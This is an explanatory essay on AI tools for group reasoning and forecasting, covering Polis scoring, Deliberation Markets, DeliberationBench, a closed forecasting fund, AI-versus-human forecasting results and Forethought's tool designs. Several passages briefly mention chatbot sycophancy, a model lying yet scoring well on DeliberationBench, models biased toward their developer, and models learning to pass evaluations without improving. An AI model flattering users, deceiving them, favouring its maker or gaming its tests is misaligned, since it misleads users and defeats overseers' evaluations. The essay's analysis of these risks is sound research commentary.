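Polis applies bridging to opinions instead of corrections. People vote on one another's statements, and the software records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. In a large conversation, most of the table stays blank because nobody votes on every statement.

The software groups people who vote alike, whatever party they support. It treats each person's votes as a position in a space with one dimension per statement, so 500 statements give 500 dimensions. To simplify this, it finds the two directions along which people differ most and uses them to draw everyone on a flat map. It then places a few centre points on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its people, and repeats the last two steps until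 the groups stop changing. It tries different numbers of groups and keeps the division whose groups are tightest and furthest apart.

The consensus score rewards statements that do well in every group. For each group, the software calculates a smoothed rate of agreement:

agreement in a group = (agree votes + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2)

It then multiplies the rates of all the groups together. The smoothing keeps a few votes from counting for too much. If only one member of a group has voted on a statement, and that member agreed, the smoothed rate is two-thirds instead of 100%.

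Two statements about night buses might each have 60% support from 200 people, who are split into two groups of 100. If the first statement gets 90 votes from one group and 30 from the other, it scores 91/102 × 31/102, or about 0.27. If the second gets 60 votes from each group, it scores 61/102 × 61/102, or about 0.36. For a given average level of support, the product is highest when both groups agree equally, so the second statement ranks higher.

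Every group has the same weight, whatever its size. This protects minorities, since 20 people who vote alike can lower a statement's score as much as 2,000 can. It also gives an organised faction a reason to vote as a block so that it becomes its own group. Scores from different conversations aren't comparable, because a statement with 60% support in each of three groups scores only 0.21. A bland statement from which a council would learn nothing, such as "The city should be a good place to live", would score close to 1 and could beat a useful one.

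The fellowship paid to extend Polis, a tool that is more than a decade old and already had users. The extension, Polis 2.0, is meant for conversations too large for anyone to read, and uses language models to sort statements by topic and summarise where people agree. Finland's innovation fund Sitra made its own version of Polis in December 2025.

Megill's team tried it in a survey of more than 1,000 Americans about their views on AI. Such a survey can find positions that opposing groups share, which an ordinary poll might miss, but it is less precise than the number of participants suggests. If 1,000 people all answer a question, the margin of error is about three percentage points. On Polis, each person sees only some of the statements, so a statement might get only 200 votes, 100 of them from one group. The margin would then be about seven points overall and ten for that group, so small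 differences between consensus scores may be due to chance. These margins also assume a random sample, and people who volunteer for a conversation about AI may care about it more than most.

The Habermas Machine writes a new statement for a group to consider, whereas Polis mostly finds the best statements people have already written. Neither tool can show that the group is right. A council could at least test whether the agreement is real by showing the top-scoring statements to residents who hadn't taken part and checking whether those statements also win support on both sides.

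### Deliberation Markets: from argument to probability

In a prediction market, people bet on an event and the price serves as a forecast. If a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens sells for 70 cents, the event has roughly a 70% chance. The price doesn't show the bettors' reasons, which makes it hard to combine what different people know. In Deliberation Markets, people submit written arguments, and a language model reads each one and revises the probability.

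Suppose a bill at first seems equally likely to pass or fail, and two people then each forecast a 70% chance that it passes. If they read the same newspaper story, the combined forecast should stay at 70%, because the second person adds nothing. If each has separate evidence, their odds of 7 to 3 multiply to give 49 to 9, or about 84%. A reader can tell which case applies from the two people's explanations, but not from their numbers alone.

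Srinivasan and three co-authors developed a theory of this in *Tell Me Why* (2025). They designed a way of rewarding explanations under which honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying as long as the others are honest. The tool probably grew out of that work. The theorem is about ideal reasoners, though, and a language model may respond to an argument's length or confidence as well as its content.

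In the demonstration, a single argument moved the estimate from 32% to 65%. This shows that the tool responds to arguments, which it must do to be useful, but not that the new estimate was better. A persuasive argument built on an invented poll might have moved it just as far. The change lowers the squared error from 0.46 to 0.12 if the event happens and raises it from 0.10 to 0.42 if it doesn't. It therefore improves the expected Brier score only if the true chance is above 48.5%, halfway between the two estimates.

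One remedy is to pay writers according to how much they improve the score once the outcome is known. Whoever wrote that argument would gain 0.34 points if the event happened and lose 0.32 if it didn't, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would expect to lose points by submitting it. This discourages bluffing, but it works slowly on questions that take years to resolve, and it can't deter a lobbyist who values moving the forecast more than the penalty.

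No accuracy test of Deliberation Markets appears to have been published. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) uses a design that would suit one. AI agents first make independent forecasts, then read the forecasts and reasons of everyone in their group of three, criticise them and update. Scoring both rounds against what happened shows whether the exchange helped. Srinivasan could do the same with human arguments, and add some false ones to see how far they move the estimate. If the change in Brier score typically varies by 0.1 from one question to the next, a test with 100 questions could reliably detect an average improvement of about 0.03, but not one much smaller.

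### DeliberationBench: a standard for influence

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares a chatbot's influence on people's opinions with that of a deliberative poll. The aim is to tell whether a chatbot that changes someone's mind about nuclear power, for example, has informed her or manipulated her, without first deciding who is right about nuclear power. In a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing papers, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The change in their answers estimates how public opinion would shift if people had time to consider the issues. People on opposite sides might accept this as a fair way to change minds, even if they dislike some of the results.

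The benchmark uses 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as a wealth tax, ranked-choice voting and how human-like chatbots should be. The team recruited 4,088 Americans online. Each person rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, before and after talking to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, for about ten minutes on average. The rest were a control group and talked about travel.

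About 44% of those who discussed the topic said the chatbot had changed their views. More importantly, average opinion tended to move most on the proposals where it had moved in the polls, and in the same direction. This link was statistically significant for the proposals on American politics (p = 0.02) and on AI (p = 0.01), and the control group showed no such link. The six models had very similar effects, even though people rated GPT-5 well below the others for accuracy and enjoyment, so users' impressions of a chatbot seem to be a poor guide to how it affects their opinions.

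But the chatbots did not bring people closer together. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the original polls but barely changed after the chatbot conversations. The spread of opinion grew slightly, though not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be responsible, since a chatbot is more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear, but they didn't test this.

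This matters because the main comparison uses averages, which can hide very different changes. Average support for a wealth tax rises from 5 to 6 if everyone moves up a point, which looks like the public learning something. It rises by the same amount if half the people move up four points and the other half move down two, which looks more like the public becoming more divided.

The polls are also a contestable standard, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can choose the experts and write the briefing papers from a neutral position. The idea that good influence works through open discussion among equals comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls also go out of date, and the team left out immigration because the facts had changed so much. A well-informed chatbot might improve on a poll whose briefing papers had missed something, but it would score lower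 on the benchmark for doing so.

Calling the standard procedural raises another problem. The standard is appealing because a deliberative poll changes minds by a fair process, but the benchmark measures only where opinions end up. A model that lied to its users would score well if its lies moved their opinions in the same direction as the polls. Hewitt and colleagues accept that different mechanisms can produce similar results, and they advise developers against training models to match the polls. Such training could raise a model's score without making the model more honest.

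They recommend investigating large disagreements between a chatbot and the polls one at a time, especially where the chatbot's influence would benefit the company that made it. For example, if a model consistently turned people against rules on chatbots that the polls' participants had come to favour, its developer would need to explain why. A test like this is cheap enough for outsiders to repeat on each new model without the developer's cooperation. The Future of Life Foundation funded part of this work, as did the Cosmos Institute through a joint grant with the free-speech group FIRE.

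## Late 2025 to spring 2026: a call for forecasting and reasoning tools, and the closing of its fund

The fellowship paid for prototypes, but in late 2025 a much larger funder, Coefficient Giving, offered enough money to build tools properly and test them. It planned to spend $8–10 million on projects lasting six months to two years, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million. That total was roughly five to eleven times the estimated cost of the fellowship's stipends and computing power, and would have paid for about 25 projects at $350,000 each.

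Anyone in the world could apply, though companies and individuals had to meet a higher standard than nonprofits. Coefficient Giving considered how likely a project was to succeed and how much it could improve high-stakes decisions, meaning those with a sizable effect on many people. It especially had in mind officials, scientists and executives who deal with catastrophic risks from AI or biotechnology, but it expected most of the tools to be useful more generally. Applicants could strengthen their case by showing that these decision-makers wanted the tool. That evidence was optional, which matters for the argument about forecasting that broke out a few months later.

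The call covered AI for forecasting and for sound reasoning. Coefficient Giving was more confident about forecasting and expected to fund more of it.

### The tools on the list

Coefficient Giving was mainly interested in forecasts that need judgement, such as those about nuclear war, where there is no long series of data to extrapolate from as there is for the weather. Its list began with AI forecasters for such questions.

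A model builder is a tool that turns a forecaster's reasoning into a small program that other people can inspect. To estimate how many hospital bed-days a flu season will require, for example, the program might multiply 2 million infections by a 1% chance of needing hospital and a stay of five days, which gives 100,000. A doctor who thinks the chance is 2% can change that one number and get 200,000. The tool SquiggleAI already wrote programs of this kind, with a range of values for each input instead of a single number.

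Coefficient Giving wanted forecasts to come with written rationales because a good record is often not enough to convince a decision-maker, who also needs to see the reasons for a forecast. But a model can produce a convincing explanation that had nothing to do with its answer. The call suggested a test for this. If a model forecasts a 20% chance that a bill will pass, and its rationale gives the finance minister's opposition as the reason, a tester can rewrite the background information so that she supports the bill. If the forecast stays at 20%, her opposition wasn't the real reason.

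Companies soon supplied rationales without grant funding. By August 2026, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) had presented the written reasoning of three commercial AI forecasters alongside human experts' forecasts.

The sound-reasoning half of the call included fact tracers, which follow a claim back to its source, and argument analysers, which break a text into premises and conclusions. An analyser given the argument "crime rose after the council dimmed the street lights, so it should turn them up again" would identify the unstated premise that the dimming caused the rise. It might then prompt the reader to check whether crime also rose in towns that had not dimmed their lights.

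### From a vague question to forecastable parts

Decision-makers rarely ask questions that anyone can score. Suppose a health minister asks whether air filters in schools would make the country safer in a pandemic. She hasn't said which pandemic, how much safer, or compared with what. Coefficient Giving wanted tools that would find measurable quantities on which the answer depends and turn each one into a question with a date. For the minister, the result might look like this, with invented forecasts:

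| Question | Forecast |
|---|---|
| If the government buys filters for all 20,000 schools in 2027, what share of schools will have them running in January 2029? | 60% |
| In those schools, by how much will the filters cut the days pupils miss through colds and flu that winter? | 15% |
| How many days would pupils in all schools miss that winter without filters? | 20 million |
| How much will the filters cost? | $100 million |

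If absence is similar across schools, the filters would prevent 60% × 15% = 9% of the missed days, or 1.8 million, at a cost of about $56 per day prevented in the first winter. If only 30% of schools keep the filters running, the cost doubles to about $111. So the minister has learned to ask who will maintain the filters, which she hadn't originally asked about.

Colds and flu stand in for the pandemic here because they come every winter. Coefficient Giving thought decomposition was especially important for catastrophic risks because direct feedback on them is rare or late. The substitution is the weakest part of the answer. Filters that work against flu may do less against a new virus, and schools might close in a pandemic anyway. The minister also can't learn from the forecasts how much a day at school is worth.

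### The fund closes

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, first said it would take proposals until at least 30 January 2026, then moved the deadline to 6 February. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving said it was winding down the Forecasting Fund. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but it expected to fund fewer projects than it had announced. It had told applicants that it aimed to respond within six to eight weeks, which for anyone who applied on the last day meant between 20 March and 3 April. The fund stopped being active on 30 March.

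Coefficient Giving gave no reason in either notice and didn't list any grants from the call. It said it would keep making "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. On 19 March a University of Washington research centre advertised another Coefficient Giving call, for courses, fellowships and conferences. The notice, CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), still included forecasting and AI for epistemics among the eligible subjects.

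Coefficient Giving had therefore closed its dedicated fund but not abandoned the subject. In an online discussion, one reader put the fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million, and a critic of such grants doubted that the total would drop below $5 million in 2026 or 2027. The reader also thought the change might make the grants more useful, because each would presumably have to meet the standards of whichever fund paid for it. That may be only a small obstacle for a forecasting project about AI, but a general fact-tracing tool could find it harder to compete with work aimed directly at the dangers of AI.

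### How accurate AI forecasters became

In the call, Coefficient Giving said that leading general models might forecast as well as superforecasters before 2030, even without special software. In a survey published in February 2026, superforecasters' median forecast was that AI would beat their score on ForecastBench by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Several systems matched them five months later.

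Those systems could use searches and other scaffolding, so they don't quite settle Coefficient Giving's prediction, which was about models alone. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, put general models only about six months behind specialised forecasters in November and expected them to match top humans by the end of the year. Coefficient Giving was right about the direction, but its timeline was probably about three years too cautious.

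Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Software writes half of them from templates, using data series such as share prices and counts of armed conflict. The other half come from prediction sites, where people forecast events like elections. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in July that AI had matched superforecasters on the data questions in May. Cassi AI's system had since become the first named system to rank above them on the prediction-site questions. Over both kinds of question, the comparison between Cassi and the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction 41% of the time.

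The human forecasts in this comparison are old and rather few. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered once, on 21 July 2024, and by August 2026 only 57 of their market questions had been resolved, according to a pseudonymous analysis by Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*. The AI systems answered different questions, most of them much later, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells the superforecasters' services, but these are real weaknesses. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

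Good Judgment also asked whether the leading systems were forecasting or mostly copying. On market questions, ForecastBench gives every forecaster the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who simply submitted that price would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where answering 50% every time scores about 50. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better once Dominus corrected for having run 527 tests.

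So the human forecasters also had the market price to work from, and improved on it only slightly. The claim of parity still stands, but parity is worth less where a busy market exists, because a decision-maker can read most of the answer off the price for free. An AI forecaster is more valuable where there is no market, but the benchmark's own simple test models did badly without a price. They scored 51.5, barely better than answering 50% to every question, compared with 68.1 when they had the price. Those models are much weaker than Cassi's system, though, and nobody outside Cassi can run the same comparison on that system.

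### A closer match

Metaculus runs a better contest, FutureEval, in which humans and AI programs ("bots") answer the same questions at about the same time. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots answered 297 questions in the spring round. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves. The bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

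Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the other 198 questions and combined their forecasts into a team. Choosing them on separate questions matters, because the ten bots that happened to do best against the humans would have been partly lucky. For a yes-or-no question, it then compared the probabilities that the two teams had given to the outcome that occurred:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

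Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals gave 70% to something that happened and the bots gave 60%, the bots score −15. The last column below gives a similar example for each season's average. The newest result, for summer 2026, comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December.

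| Season | Bots' average score | Equivalent bot forecast when the professionals said 70% and were right |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

Neither of the 2026 gaps was statistically significant. The spring data were consistent with anything from a lead of 4.9 points for the professionals to a lead of 2.4 for the bots. When Good Judgment wrote its criticism in July, it could still point to Metaculus's professionals leading "by a large margin". The spring results, published in September, did not support that claim.

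The best individual forecasters are still human, but only four of the ten professionals outscored every bot in summer, down from nine in spring. A buyer's choice of bots also matters, because a team made of all 274 entrants scored −12.08, about as badly as the best bots of 2024. The questions also resolve within months, so matching the professionals on a carmaker's quarterly deliveries is weak evidence that bots can forecast a treaty's effects in 2035.

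Hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in spring, competing for a share of $50,000 in prizes. According to Metaculus, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donate money towards entrants' model costs. To be worthwhile, a $500,000 grant for another general forecaster would have had to produce better results than hobbyists were already getting with this support. Coefficient Giving had been more confident about the forecasting half of its call than the reasoning half, but forecasting turned out to need its funding less.

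### What scaffolding added

In each round Metaculus also enters its own plain bots. Each one runs a search, gives a model the results and a standard prompt of about 30 lines, repeats the forecast five times and combines the answers. The best of them fell from second out of 96 in spring 2025 to 14th out of 134 that autumn and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus concludes that the other bot makers' scaffolding has improved.

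That is probably true, but the ranks exaggerate it. As the field grew, the best plain bot fell from the top 2% to about the top 10% and then stayed there (14th of 134, then 18th of 173). The best plain bot in spring also used an older model, GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten best bots in the survey of makers used GPT-5.4. Some of the gap that seems due to clever software may therefore be due to newer models.

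The survey itself doesn't show which scaffolding works. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* compared 33 features of the spring bots with their scores, using at most 42 bots for each. The strongest link was with the model, since bots that used GPT-5.4 for the final answer tended to do better (a correlation of 0.42). Among the other features:

| Feature | Correlation with score |
|---|---|
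| Checks similar questions or markets | 0.34 |
| Reads web pages directly | 0.33 |
| More hours of development | 0.32 |
| Breaks the question into subquestions and researches them | 0.24 |
| Estimates how often similar events happen | 0.02 |
| Has the model criticise its own forecast | −0.07 |
| Pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100% | −0.30 |

None of these links is significant after correcting for testing 33 features at once. Four had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce one or two, so some of them may be real. But the features tend to occur together. Someone who spends 300 hours on a bot is also more likely to pay for the newest model and write a web reader.

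After the previous round, Metaculus had drawn a bolder conclusion from 39 developers' answers, that scaffolding matters much more once everybody uses a leading model. Both findings can be true, because scaffolding can separate bots that run on the same model even if most of the differences across the whole field come from the model. If general models are about six months behind the specialists, a forecaster funded by a two-year grant will lose its lead before the grant ends unless the team keeps rebuilding the software.

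### Should philanthropists pay for forecasting at all?

Soon after the fund closed, a forecaster who had been ranked first on the prediction site Manifold for about a year argued online that effective altruists, who try to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good, should stop funding forecasting. He estimated that the movement's donors had spent nearly $100 million on it, but he saw very few decisions that had demonstrably improved as a result.

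He thought the field had started with a tool and then looked for problems to solve with it. He argued that if forecasts were useful, most of the money would have gone to teams answering important questions, but it had gone to platforms, tournaments and software. He accepted that a funder might reasonably gamble on a long shot, but thought it had to stop when the gamble failed. He contrasted forecasting with causes that had concrete results, such as hens out of cages or about 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity. He thought the funding had continued for cultural reasons, because forecasting is an enjoyable game for the kind of person who joins the movement, and a player who moves a market from 57% to 53% can feel that he has improved the world's knowledge.

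The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute disclosed his interest at the start of a long reply. He said the institute's work had informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models and reached senior US national security officials, but he couldn't share most of the details. He also pointed to citations in the *International AI Safety Report* and the *New York Times*. He thought the fair comparison was with think tanks and public data projects such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are spread thinly and hard to trace.

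He did give one example that outsiders can examine. In an earlier tournament, the institute's forecasters had predicted that AI would soon get nearly full marks on most existing benchmarks. That prediction partly inspired Coefficient Giving to call for better benchmarks. The forecast therefore affected a decision, but the decision was made by a philanthropic funder that already believed in forecasting, rather than by one of the ministries or companies the field hopes to reach.

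The comparison with think tanks seems right to me as far as it goes, but it lowers the standard of proof without meeting it.

Citations show that people noticed the research. The confidential cases may be excellent, but a donor who can't see them has to take the institute's word for it. Another commenter added that a forecast can influence a decision without improving it. For example, a company might adopt a weaker safety policy because forecasters underestimated a risk. The chief executive conceded some of this, saying that the field's impact was far from what he had long hoped for and that both experts and superforecasters had often underestimated progress in AI.

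The critic had also listed the Swift Centre, a British forecasting group, among the organisations that had received millions of dollars for research and teaching. Its executive director corrected him, saying that the centre had not received millions and that most of its income came from organisations that paid for forecasts to inform their own decisions. Paying clients are some evidence that the forecasts are useful. Yet the director agreed with much of the criticism. He thought forecasting had probably received too much funding, and that the vast majority had gone to the wrong things, namely platforms and research. He said nobody had funded the work he considered most valuable, helping institutions apply forecasts to real decisions, which is also the work his centre sells.

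An academic who runs a platform for forecasting the results of social science studies suggested putting numbers on the dispute by asking how much money an organisation spends, what share of it forecasts inform, and how much better that share is spent as a result. If forecasts informed 1% of spending and made that 1% achieve 5% more, they would have to reach organisations that spend $200 billion between them to repay $100 million. A field that advises governments could conceivably reach that much spending, but nobody has measured either percentage. The academic didn't know of any randomised trial on the question and was working on one.

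### What cheap forecasts change

Most of the $100 million went to forecasting by people. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer. The AI forecast he bought in the summer cost $8. With AI, an official can now ask her exact question instead of searching a public site for a similar one, and can ask it again when the facts change.

This addresses a common complaint about forecasts. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) observes that decision-makers seldom know what to do with a single probability. They need to know why an event is likely and what would make it less so, and asking a human team these follow-up questions is often too slow and expensive. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, but a year earlier he had written that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and he has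 since publicly changed his mind.

AI forecasting is least proven on the questions that matter most for policy. The minister with the air filters needs conditional forecasts of what will happen if she buys them and what will happen if she doesn't. AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it around late 2025, according to Alexander. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions and expected it to improve gradually. The institute was preparing a new test.

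Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Schools that keep their filters running may be better managed in general, and their pupils might miss fewer days with or without the filters. A forecaster could then correctly predict lower absence in those schools, but the minister would be wrong to conclude that the filters caused it. One remedy Alexander describes is to forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare those that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but feasible for a machine. The institute is testing this approach in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows, which they can't do with a school system.

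AI forecasters, like human ones, also tend to underestimate AI progress, the subject the funders care about most. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and that AI did solve one. A single miss like this proves little, but he describes underestimates of AI progress as a yearly pattern.

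When forecasts are good, their price matters more than the critic allows. Most forecasts, even accurate ones, don't change any decisions. Suppose that storing a vaccine costs $10 million and would save $100 million if an outbreak came. Storing it is worthwhile if the chance of an outbreak is above 10%. If officials believe the chance is 30% and a better forecast is 40%, they will store the vaccine either way. Only a forecast below 10% would change the decision. If the forecast is 6% and correct, cancelling the order saves $10 million and gives up an expected $6 million, a gain of $4 million.

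When each forecast took a team several weeks, a ministry had to guess in advance which decisions were worth forecasting. At $8 per forecast, it can check 500 decisions for $4,000, and a single one like the vaccine order would save $4 million. But the ministry saves that money only if an official is willing to cancel the order because of a program's 6% forecast. If she isn't, the critic's complaint still holds, because the 500 forecasts have changed nothing.

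## February to April 2026: Forethought's designs, and its turn from building tools to trust

In early 2026 Forethought published designs for tools that would help people decide what to believe. By April it was more worried about how people would know which of these tools to trust. For example, an official may have good reason not to cancel an order based on a program's forecast, because she probably can't tell whether the program deserves her trust.

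Forethought's series *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes 19 possible technologies in five groups. Forethought wanted to help people picture such tools and to encourage builders, and it expected some of the real products to look quite different. The first group concerns collective epistemics, which is how well a group or society finds out, shares and agrees on what is true. Cotton-Barratt, Vaintrob and Sourbut had written about these technologies in December 2025.

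### Five tools for collective epistemics

The first design in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), "community notes for everything", would extend X's corrections to the rest of the web. A small card with context and links would appear beside a misleading claim on any page. Collecting ratings takes hours, so a program would predict whether a broad range of the page's readers would find the note helpful and, if so, show it immediately. Real ratings would later correct the prediction. Forethought guessed that a tweet-length post would use about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments AI companies charge for) and cost 1 to 10 cents. For a post with 10,000 readers, that is at most a thousandth of a cent per reader.

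Rhetoric highlighting would mark sentences that mislead without quite being false, through selective quotation, insinuation or a citation that doesn't support the point. The software would split a text into its explicit and implied claims, fetch the relevant passages from the works it cites, look for different kinds of fault, and underline the most important ones. Writers could also run it on their own drafts. A person reads about 600 sentences in an hour. Checking them with five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens per call would use three million tokens, which Forethought priced at between $1 and hundreds of dollars. Few people would pay this for their own reading, but a newspaper could pay it once for all its readers. A simpler first product would be a button that checks whether a cited paper supports the author's claim.

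Epistemic virtue evaluations would test AI models themselves. In a flip test, the tester asks the same question twice and changes only whose interests are at stake. For example, she might attribute a safety lapse first to the model's own developer and then to a rival. If the model is consistently harsher on the rival, it is biased towards its developer. Another test, for what Forethought calls "pedantic mode", extracts every claim that a careful reader might reasonably find in an answer and checks each one, so a sentence that is true on one reading and false on another loses marks. Forethought didn't expect many people to look up the results, but journalists might, and developers could train their models to do better on the tests. It suggested changing the tests from time to time so that models don't learn to pass them without improving.

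The other two designs are reliability tracking, which rates people and organisations on their past statements, and provenance tracing, which follows a claim back to the evidence.

### One claim, followed through two of the tools

Suppose a mayor says that speed cameras cut road deaths by 40% in other cities, and that hers will be working by June.

A provenance tracer would start with the 40% figure and find it in five newspapers. Three took it from a think tank's report, and the other two copied it from those three. The report cites a single study of 12 junctions, which found 40% fewer collisions, and doesn't mention deaths. The researchers had chosen junctions with unusually many crashes the year before, so crashes would probably have fallen anyway.

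The reader now knows that five apparent sources are one. If five independent reports each had a one-in-five chance of being wrong, the chance of all five being wrong would be 1 in 3,125, but because these reports all depend on the same study, that chance is still one in five. Forethought wanted the software to detect circular citations, for a similar reason, and to adjust for known conflicts of interest.

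A reliability tracker would assess the mayor's record instead. It would collect her public statements and sort a sample of them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would check the facts against primary sources, the predictions against what happened, and the promises against what she delivered and when. Suppose she was right on 27 of 30 factual claims but kept only 6 of 20 promises on time. A resident would have good reason to doubt the June date. He would also have reason to believe the 40% figure, which is wrong, because a track record only shows how reliable her claims are on average. He would need the trace to see what is wrong with this particular claim.

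Twenty promises are also too few for a precise rating. The mayor's true rate of keeping promises could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%, and it would take around 200 promises to narrow that to six percentage points either way. Forethought expected a useful record to need hundreds or thousands of claims and to cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars per person.

Vague claims are harder to score. Forethought's best guess was to average the score over the plausible interpretations, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose the mayor says only that cameras "transform road safety". If 60% of listeners take this to mean fewer collisions, which the study supports, and 40% take it to mean fewer deaths, which it doesn't, she scores 0.6. Her precise claim about deaths scores 0, so the method rewards her for being vague. Scoring her on the worst reasonable interpretation, as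 pedantic mode does for AI models, would remove that reward but would be harsh on anyone who speaks casually.

### Three tools for strategic awareness

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes another set of designs that would help people understand what is going on and what may happen next. One of them, "ambient superforecasting", would make getting a good forecast as easy as searching the web. In Forethought's illustration, a user asks how good British AI will be in two years. The program would choose a few measurable versions of the question, forecast each one, and explain how these versions might differ from what she meant. It might also warn her if its record on such questions was poor.

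"Scenario planning on tap" resembles Deep Future, the fellowship's scenario tool, but would simulate each situation hundreds of times. AI models would play the main actors, and another model would act as game master and decide the outcome of their choices. Suppose 240 out of 400 simulations of a border dispute end in a ceasefire. Chance alone would shift that 60% by only about five percentage points either way. But every run uses the same game master, so if it is biased towards diplomacy, all 400 share the error and running more won't help. Forethought recognised this weakness and suggested testing the method on past events.

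The third tool would automate open-source intelligence. A reader who clicked on a news story would see who stood to gain from the events in it and what those events suggest about undisclosed facts. In one version, readers could enter their own starting beliefs. Suppose a company blames a foreign state for a hack, its competitors blame an employee, and the public evidence is three times as likely if an employee did it. A reader who began by giving the employee theory a 50% chance should raise that to 75%, and one who began at 20% should raise it to 43%. The two readers would still disagree, but they could see that the disagreement comes from their starting beliefs.

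All three tools take time to use well and may need a lot of computing power, so Forethought expected governments and companies to be the main users at first. Someone in each organisation would have to risk their reputation by championing the tool. Forethought also warned that schemers could use the tools to plan, and that if more computing power keeps improving foresight, the richest users could outmanoeuvre everyone else. It thought the tools would do more good than harm but called this a judgement worth revisiting.

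The remaining groups cover personal decisions and dealings between people. A "guardian angel" would warn someone about to do something she might regret. Other designs include fast facilitation for groups, automated negotiation and arbitration, and confidential inspectors like the one Vaintrob described in 2025.

### Would cheap checking make honesty pay?

Forethought expected most of the benefit of the collective tools to come from speakers, who would lie less if they knew that lying would make them look bad. It described two stable states. In a high-honesty society, people frown on lies and think suspected lies are worth investigating, so honesty is usually the best policy. In a low-honesty society, everyone expects lies, liars face little penalty, and people struggle to know what to believe.

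Suppose a politician gains 10 points of support from a false claim if nobody exposes it and loses 40 if somebody does. If the chance of exposure is p, lying gains her 10(1 − p) − 40p points on average, which is positive only when p is below 20%. If checking took little effort, the chance of exposure could easily rise above 20%. But if voters barely mind lies, she might lose only 2 points when exposed, and lying would gain her support on average until the chance of exposure reached 83%.

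Checking tools make dishonesty more likely to be exposed, but the penalty depends on how much voters care. The tools may therefore be better at keeping an honest society honest than at reforming a dishonest one. Forethought answered a similar worry by arguing that new technology unsettles old habits, so a society might be unusually open to changing course now. That is plausible, but Forethought gave no example of a dishonest society that became honest because checking got easier. One of its smaller suggestions, to assess companies' public statements and sell the results to investors, avoids the problem. An investor who catches a company exaggerating can sell its shares the same day, even if the public doesn't care.

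The penalty also depends on people accepting the same standard. Forethought suggested letting users choose which sources to trust and adjust the scoring method. More people might then accept the tool, but the mayor's supporters could choose sources that agree with her, and she would keep a high score among the voters she needs. A single standard would hurt her more, but it would give a lot of power to whoever set it.

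Hidden bias in the underlying models makes a common standard even harder. In the exchange about bias in Forethought's newsletter, the reply on FLF's behalf had also suggested epistemic virtue evaluations as a foundation for the other tools. The reader, who wanted a model with fully published training data, agreed that such tests were important but didn't think passing them would win people over. Sourbut discussed a related proposal, publishing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), on the Future of Life Institute podcast *How AI Can Help Humanity Reason Better (with Oly Sourbut)* (2026). According to Video Highlight's summary, he thought this would do little to reveal the model's biases because people can't read the weights, and he preferred to combine tests for bias with public participation of the kind Wikipedia allows. Testers could do both by adapting X's bridging method,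 asking people on the left and right to rate the test questions and keeping only the ones that both sides thought fair.

Speakers would also try to game the ratings. They might delete claims that had aged badly or say only safe, boring things, so Forethought proposed recording who deletes statements and who says anything interesting. A politician could still surround one important lie with 99 trivial truths and score 99%. Weighting claims by importance would prevent this, but somebody would have to decide which claims are important.

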